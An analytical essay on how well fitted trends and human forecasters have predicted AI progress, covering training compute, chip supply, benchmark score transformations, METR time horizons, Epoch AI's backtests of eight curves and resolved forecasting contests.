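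How the forecaster treats the year after Grok 4 changes her baseline. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the record grew by about 4.3 times a year. If she carries Grok 4's value forward to July 2026 as though nothing larger existed, average growth drops to 3.4 times a year. If she fills the gap with values from the old trend, the trend will seem to have continued because she assumed that it did. It is better to end the window at the last well-supported estimate and treat the time since then as part of the forecast horizon. The horizon from Grok 4 to July 2027 is two years, even if she makes her forecast in July 2026. With growth of four to six times a year, her forecast for July 2027 is 8 × 10^27 to 1.8 × 10^28, before any allowance for a regime change.

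Sevilla and colleagues had already listed undisclosed models as one possible reason for the apparent slowdown between 2016 and 2022. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also described slower growth among the largest models in the early 2020s. If companies become more secretive as their models grow, a baseline built on published figures will lag behind actual compute even when compute grows at a constant rate.

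### Spending and capacity

Spending on compute can rise quickly even when individual training runs don't get larger. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported by The Information. That is an 80% increase over a period when the company moved to a flagship model with a smaller training run. Epoch AI also reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

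In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. It cited the world's total hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as evidence that absolute limits were far away. By 2026, annual capital spending on AI alone was approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Much of this spending pays for computing that leading AI developers don't use, so it would be a poor guide to the size of the next training run.

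The cost of individual training runs is a separate series. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They spread the price of the chips over the chips' working life instead of charging it all to one run. *Trends in AI* now gives 3.5-fold growth, which is above that interval. The two estimates may cover different periods and models, so the difference doesn't prove that growth has accelerated. If costs do grow 3.5-fold a year in the coming years, a two-year forecast at the 2.4-fold rate will be too low by a factor of about two.

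AI chip sales are a recent case where a trend baseline would have been too high. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when demand surged after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate would have been 2.4 times too high after one year and almost six times too high after two. Total capacity reacts more slowly than sales because it includes chips sold in earlier years, and it would keep rising even if sales stopped growing.

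Quarterly figures can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a rate that would give 16-fold growth over a year. But the number of chips rose by only about 65%. The rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful model, which won't recur every quarter.

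Performance per dollar also improves unevenly as new chip generations arrive. It has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. A baseline from the flat period would have missed the doubling, and one from the steep period would have projected the gains from the switch to Blackwell as if they would continue at the same rate.

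Construction plans can provide information that past growth doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so outsiders can often learn of large additions in advance. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest site's computing power would then have grown about 2.2-fold a year, if Meta keeps to its schedule and nobody builds a larger site first.

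Chip supply may eventually limit the growth of training compute. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, its share of new capacity doubles every year. Starting from 2%, that share would reach 100% within six years. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because other organisations hold so much of it. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the industry can make.

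Longer training runs, another source of past growth, may reach a limit sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the time developers spend training the largest language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If run times then stopped growing and other trends continued, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. After two years, a baseline that still assumed fivefold growth would be almost twice the actual figure. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster, so the expected limit justifies a wider forecast range but doesn't determine which growth rate to use.

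## How well do fitted trends predict AI benchmark results?

A straight line can work well for the logarithm of compute, but it fails on raw benchmark percentages. It predicted scores that were too high near the top of the scale in the ARC-AGI example, and it can also predict scores that are far too low near the bottom.

### Why percentages need a transformation

Suppose capability rises by 14 ECI points a year and a benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, 0.21. If the best model scores 5% this year, the ECI's logistic formula gives 0.3% for last year, 50% for next year, 95% for the year after and 99.7% for the year after that.

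A forecaster who adds the latest yearly gain to the latest score would expect about 10% next year, when the true figure is 50%. A year later she would add 45 points and correctly forecast 95%, but the year after that she would forecast 140%, which is above the maximum score of 100%.

The usual remedy is to convert each score p into its log-odds, or logit:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

In the logistic formula, the logit is a(C − D), so it rises in a straight line whenever capability does. In the example, it rises from −5.9 to −2.9, 0, 2.9 and 5.9. The forecaster extends that line and converts the result back into a percentage, which amounts to fitting an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to the scores.

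The logit transformation magnifies small errors in scores near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from one correct answer to two raises the logit by 0.70, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by only 0.04. At the pace in the example, the first increase equals about three months of progress and the second about five days. The logit is undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%.

The forecaster also needs to know the real floor and ceiling. Guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, and a perfect model can't reach 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. If the true ceiling is 90%, a score of 85% has a logit of 2.8 instead of 1.7, so the benchmark is much closer to saturation than it looks. For a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) rescales each score before fitting:

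adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum score − guessing rate)

The shape of the curve between the limits seems to matter less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the sigmoid with a clipped straight line, which rises evenly from 0 to 100% and is flat on either side. The two fit held-out data almost equally well.

### Scales that last longer

In the example, the benchmark goes from 5% to 95% in two years, which leaves little time to establish a trend. The ECI and METR's time horizon last longer because each puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. For each model's time horizon, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

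chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[ln h − ln t]))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of h, so steady percentage growth in h appears as a straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth over time is an empirical finding. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, objects that the straight line follows almost automatically from the logistic assumption, and that overall accuracy alone is enough to derive the horizons. The assumption does determine how accuracy converts into a horizon, but not how much accuracy improves from one year to the next.

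Their own criticism is more damaging for forecasts. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better.

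METR's time horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in just under two years, and most of that increase was in the range where progress was easy. A growth rate fitted to those years could be too high for later ones.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves forecast data they hadn't been fitted to. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In the formulas below, t is the time in years since the first observation.

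| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope for reasoning models |
| Line with optional break | One or two segments, chosen by BIC | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by p, which exceeds 1 |
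| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

For METR's measure, even the straight line means exponential growth in minutes, because the data are already logarithms.

Epoch AI backtested each curve with an expanding window, moving the cutoff forward by one observation at a time. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2.

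Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error for the next value alone and for all values within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cutoff. It chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance, to balance a useful forecasting distance against the short history of the data. The six-month error includes every value up to six months after the cutoff, so many of the forecasts it covers were for only a few weeks or months ahead.

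A burst of releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, one by carrying the record forward and the other by drawing a line between records. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping any one observation, or any tenth of the daily data, would change the best curve.

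Across the first three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other line. The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data. On each single measure, however, several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. Two curves that agree for six months can differ greatly after three years, especially if one is a hyperbola.

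On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark tests something developers haven't trained for, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. It also says it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The forecasts for this benchmark began four months after the first reasoning models came out, so they don't test whether any method could have predicted that change.

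The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them convenient for training. Epoch AI warns that progress in other fields may not have accelerated as much.

Epoch AI's written results rank the curves, and an interactive chart shows the sizes of the errors. The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough check of how large a six-month error can be. The record at the end of 2025 was 155.1. Extending the average growth of the previous two years gives a forecast of 162.3 for mid-2026, and extending the previous year's growth gives 161.3. The actual record was 162.5, so these forecasts were 0.2 and 1.2 points too low. A forecast using the older line's 6 points a year would have been 4.4 points too low. The first two errors are small, but they come from a half-year in which the trend continued.

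### What a forecaster could have known

The expanding window kept later data out of each fit, but Epoch AI drew up the list of curves in 2026. In early 2024, forecasters had no reason to fit a separate line to reasoning models, because the first ones appeared that September. The test therefore shows that the split describes the change well, but not that a forecaster would have chosen it beforehand.

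Even in late 2024, she would have had to decide what defined the new group. Epoch AI says the distinction isn't clear-cut because several things changed within a few months. Developers let models use more computing power when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models write out their reasoning.

She would also have needed enough data to estimate the new slope. By the end of 2024, two reasoning models had set ECI records, which Epoch AI puts 6.0 points and 96 days apart. Extending that rate of 23 points a year gives 166.5 for the end of 2025, about 11 points too high. Extending the old rate of 6 points a year from the latest record gives 148.9, about 6 points too low.

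The forecaster could make a much better forecast by 16 April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 became the fourth record-setting reasoning model. A least-squares line through those four scores rises by 15.6 points a year and reaches 157.6 at the end of 2025, only 2.5 points too high. That was also the date when the search for a bend in the ECI first detected a speed-up. Knowing about reasoning models gave the forecaster a reason to look for a change, but she still had to wait seven months for a usable slope.

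Of the eight curves, the line with an optional break is closest to what she could have done without hindsight, because it uses only the data available at each cutoff to detect a break.

### Three windows on METR's series

METR's time horizons allow a direct test of window length. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods. The last column shows the forecast from each doubling time for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released the two models 73 days apart.

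| Data used | Doubling time in days | Growth a year | Forecast for Opus 4.6, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6 times | 414 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9 times | 471 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 17 times | 566 |

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 719 minutes. The forecast from the shortest window was 21% too low, the middle one 34% and the longest 42%. Using more recent data gave clearly better results here, but this is a single forecast from a single starting model. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of models, with all horizons in minutes.

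| From | To | Days | All data | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.5 | 273 | 157 | 255 | 508 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | 109 | 314 | 381 | 502 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | 182 | 407 | 561 | 889 | 719 |

When forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the middle window gives the closest result for Opus 4.5, and the shortest gives one that is almost 60% too high. When they start from GPT-5, the longest window is nearly exact. For Opus 4.6, one of the two shorter windows is too high and the other is too low by a similar amount. The Opus 4.5 forecasts aren't true backtests, because METR used that model to estimate the doubling times, but they show how much the ranking of the windows depends on the starting model.

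The measurements are also too imprecise to settle the question. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which contains all three forecasts for Opus 4.6 and METR's estimate of 719 minutes for that model. A researcher at METR (2026) wrote in January that Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty about growth, because they allow for a completely new set of tasks, while METR tested both models on largely the same ones.

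METR also changed its calculation between the two figures. Until 3 March 2026, a penalty in the fitting procedure made the success curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models. METR says correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be 256 minutes and the three forecasts would fall to 331, 377 and 453 minutes, further below 719.

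A few tasks can reverse the ranking of the windows. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40% to 431 minutes, close to the longest window's forecast of 414. Most other models' horizons change by only 5–10%. METR traces the drop mainly to a few public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

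When METR changed its formula to give every model the same slope (β), the fit predicted held-out tasks better than any alternative METR tried. That version estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 500 minutes, between the forecasts from the two shorter windows.

Results from later models can't show which window predicts best. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Starting from Opus 4.6's 719 minutes, the fastest baseline passes 16 hours after 37 days and the slowest after 82, so all three baselines' predictions were above the reliable range by the end of April. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe the Mythos result as the last on the chart. The writer Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for all the data and 129 days since 2023, with observations up to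 April 2026. The newer models and the March correction have barely changed those two averages.

The choice of window matters far more for long forecasts. From Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the three doubling times give about 22, 45 and 124 hours for the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee describes a forecast made early that year. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the employee raised the forecast to 24 because growth might have sped up. By March, the employee already considered the forecasts much too conservative.

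### A curve that flattened too early

Fitted curves can also miss because they slow down too soon. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models. The sigmoid put the point of fastest growth at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

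A sigmoid levels off at twice its value at the point of fastest growth. METR's horizons on either side of that point were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the fitted ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks was 289 minutes, although the low end of its interval was 110. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, measured on the newer tasks, was 719 minutes, more than three times the ceiling.

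The sigmoid's low error is weak evidence that it forecasts well. It has three parameters to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to values in minutes, while METR fits the exponential to their logarithms. Comparing errors in minutes therefore favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They also say they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast, only to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. Their results support that point, since the turning point for reasoning moved a year later, to June 2026, when they modelled reasoning and other abilities separately.

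METR had rejected sigmoid curves because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different predicted ceilings. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that forecasts depend heavily on the chosen curve shape and that the data do little to help choose one. A forecaster who prefers an exponential is relying on a judgement about AI progress as well as on the fit.

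### Backtests on individual benchmarks

Forecasting general ability first and then converting it to a score helps predict results on a single benchmark. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested direct and two-step methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. The direct methods fitted a sigmoid to scores as a function of release date or training compute. The two-step methods extended a linear trend in a measure of general ability, then used a sigmoid to convert the result into a benchmark score.

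One ability measure was Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The table gives the root mean square errors, in percentage points, for the best models in each test period.

| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
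| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the error of a date-based forecast by about a third. But few models counted as the best of their period, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that compute could predict average performance across a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

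Pimpale and colleagues also used Elo to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, they forecast 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available tools and prompts. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, they forecast 55% and 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an existing model, solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. That gap is more than three times the error of the best method in the backtest, so a forecast of a benchmark score means little unless it specifies the set-up.

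Their intervals for dates were very wide. With the best tools, they expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, the central date was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that most of their data predated reasoning models and that progress might be faster than they forecast.

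A sigmoid can also overshoot, even when it fits the early results well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports using a sigmoid to forecast a model's accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from its results over the first 80,000. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the sigmoid fitted the early results, but its forecast was about 11 percentage points too high. On Winogrande, another reasoning benchmark, its forecast was about 2 points too low. These errors concern improvement within one training run, not progress from one model to the next.

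In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) backtested the simplest trailing baselines on a different question, how a fixed model will score on newer test material, such as next year's patents or medical papers. They tested 19 open models on 12 datasets. Repeating the latest score gave a lower average absolute error than averaging all past scores, by about a third with yearly scores and about a fifth with monthly scores. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the reduction was 45%. With monthly scores, every time-series method they tried, including exponential smoothing and damped trends, had a lower error than repeating the latest score.

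The newest score was a better guide to benchmark results than an average over all years, which was out of date both when performance was rising and when it was falling. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did better on more recent news questions but worse on predicting citations in more recent scientific papers.

### Tasks that models can't do yet

All the methods described so far require data that include some successes. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI systems already do with minimal competence, and least reliable for tasks they can't do at all. His evidence is mostly historical. For example, a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which had become important by 2025.

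Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. That estimate is based on the tasks that existing systems could affect. Erdil considers it reasonable for a better version of the same technology, but he expects most of the gains to come from tasks AI can't yet perform.

At the pace in the logistic example, a model with a true success rate of 0.3% is two years away from 50%, but it has about a three-in-four chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test. A model ten years away from 50% would almost certainly also score zero, and a straight line fitted to zeros would forecast zero for both.

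Erdil's alternative is to reason from a task's difficulty, using the human brain's computing power and the available training data as guides. This can cover tasks without any benchmark history, but the results depend on very uncertain assumptions. For instance, he estimates that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's could take anywhere from the amount of computing already spent on the search to 10^45 operations. He also selected historical cases in which extrapolation failed, so they can't show how often it fails.

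A common scale partly solves the problem, because a forecaster who knows how hard a task is relative to tasks that models already solve can extend the trend in ability to that level. The ECI infers difficulty from models' scores, so if every model scores zero on a benchmark, forecasters can infer only that it is hard, not how hard. METR can place an unsolved task on its scale by how long the task takes a human, but it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

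## Have people forecast AI benchmarks better than simple trends?

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a promising new method or errors in a test's answer key. We can test whether this makes them more accurate by comparing their resolved forecasts with trends fitted only to data from before each forecast. New benchmarks often have almost no such data.

### Steinhardt's contest

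In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Of the other two, one tested how well models recognised actions in videos, and the other tested how well they classified images altered to mislead them.

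| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval could be, which explains part of the error, but a forecaster who hadn't reached the limit on MATH also gave a forecast that was far too low.

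A simple trend wouldn't have done better on MATH. The record was 6.9% when the benchmark came out in March 2021, and there was no earlier record to calculate growth from. Repeating 6.9% would have missed by 43 points, while the forecasters missed by 38. MMLU had a short history, at least if scores are dated by their models. Excluding models fine-tuned for the purpose, the record rose from 43.9% in July 2020 to 48.9% that October. Extending that pace from October gives 90% for June 2022. Nobody had beaten the October score by August 2021, and spreading the same gain over the whole period up to then gives only 53%. The forecasters' 57% was closer to the actual score than either trend.

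Google published the results of Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, on the day the MATH question closed. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of far too low. But the contest's MATH forecasts for later dates were also far too low. The 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the outcome was 69.6%.

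Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, gave his own forecasts for the second year and the trends he started from. On MATH, he calculated a gain of 2.9 points a month, which would put the record at 85.1% in June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large first jump, so he cut the pace to 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. He then considered possible improvements one by one, including better ways of choosing among a model's many attempts at a problem, and allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. Finally, he adjusted slightly towards the crowd's forecast on Metaculus and reached a median of 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

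For MMLU, he calculated a gain of 1.2 points a month and used 75% of that pace. He started from 74.2% instead of the actual record of 67.5%, because a model that combined the strengths of two existing models would already score 74.2%.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Latest record repeated | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend from the latest record | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Steinhardt's slowed trend | 71% | 85% |
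| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Judgement clearly helped on MATH, where the plain trend was 15.5 points too high and Steinhardt's median was 3.4 points too high. Extending the trend in log-odds instead of percentages would have given a worse forecast, of 88%. On MMLU, his median was no better than the trend from the latest record. His higher starting point raised his forecast, but his slower pace and the chance of no new model lowered it again.

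Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, ranks Hypermind last and the Metaculus crowd about level with himself. When he checked his reasoning, most of the improvements he had listed had happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He notes that two forecasts are a very small sample.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions about risks to humanity. Some participants were experts in the relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

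| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' forecasts for MATH were low partly because they missed Minerva's recent result. In the first round, according to Steinhardt, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, only 5 points above Minerva's score. They raised it in the second round.

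Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. Most of the questions concerned subjects other than AI benchmarks, so these results don't show that trends beat people on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have been useless on MATH.

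### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers for AI forecasts for 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 midway through that period, so only some respondents knew its results. Most respondents with AI experience had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

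The table uses results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Record before and after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
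| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast beat the last-value baseline on all five benchmarks. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where repeating o3's score would have missed by 9 points and the median missed by 7. It was large on OSWorld, where the baseline missed by 48 points and the median by 13. On average, about 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, but this is limited evidence of excellent calibration because the many forecasters' intervals covered only five outcomes. A different result on one benchmark could have changed the average a lot.

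The two-step trend method of Pimpale and colleagues, who published their forecasts for January 2026 shortly after the survey closed, is a harder baseline to beat. They forecast that AI models with the best available tools would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, almost the same as the survey's medians. Both sets of forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. The survey did better on RE-Bench, where the human experts' level is set at 1. Its median was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13, though that score comes from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The trend method's central estimate was that AI would not match the experts until December 2026.

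Respondents' written reasons explain some of the misses. On Cybench, many based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected the rapid rise to continue almost to the ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, which wouldn't by itself explain why scores stopped near 81%. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

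The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to about 0.6%, so assuming no change would have been far more accurate.

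### When the forecasts were too fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could automate its own development within about two years. The scenario includes figures detailed enough to check. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described.

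Some of the shortfall came from a wrong starting point. The item on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up developers' work, scored only 17%. In a reply reproduced by Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributes this mostly to a revised estimate of the level of uplift, not its growth. The group wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the beginning of that year.

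The 65% also combines measures that behaved very differently. Revenue was ahead of the scenario when the group graded it and later moved further ahead, while company valuations had been behind but roughly caught up. The grading stopped at the end of 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, though one grader doubted that including that model would have changed the result much.

A long-run trend would instead have been too low on at least one measure. By spring 2025, METR had published a seven-month doubling time for AI time horizons. Projecting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that rate gives less than half the time horizon that Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025.

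The group had noticed the slower pace before the year ended. In a discussion of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a co-author of the scenario mostly agreed that AI agents were behind schedule and that this was a reason to expect slightly later dates. Other public forecasts for 2025 were also too fast. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which none did.

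### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. In April and May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon because it has to succeed more often. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

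On 8 May, before the survey had ended, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast, with almost eight months to go, and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median.

Most simple trends gave higher forecasts than the experts did. If 80% horizons grow at the same rates as METR's 50% horizons, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach 3.7 hours by the end of December at the growth rate since 2019, 5.8 hours at the rate since 2023 and 11 hours at the rate since 2024. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than in any of these trends. None of the three trends predicted the jump in May either, as the fastest gives 1.7 hours for 8 May.

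In the *AI 2027* timelines model, a typical path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, 35 times the experts' median. The horizon would have to double every 45 days from the May record to get there. The scenario's creators don't expect this, because they think the actual pace has been slower than the scenario's.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of roughly 40. Her median is above METR's 16-hour measurement limit, so without harder tasks it will be impossible to tell how far off it was. Her January forecast for the ECI, which is easier to score, was 169. Carrying forward the average growth of 2024 and 2025 gives 169.5, so her forecast barely differed from the trend.

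She also made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do, including that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she first thought this forecast had clearly failed, then found the outcome more ambiguous. AI Digest's new survey, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds uplift.

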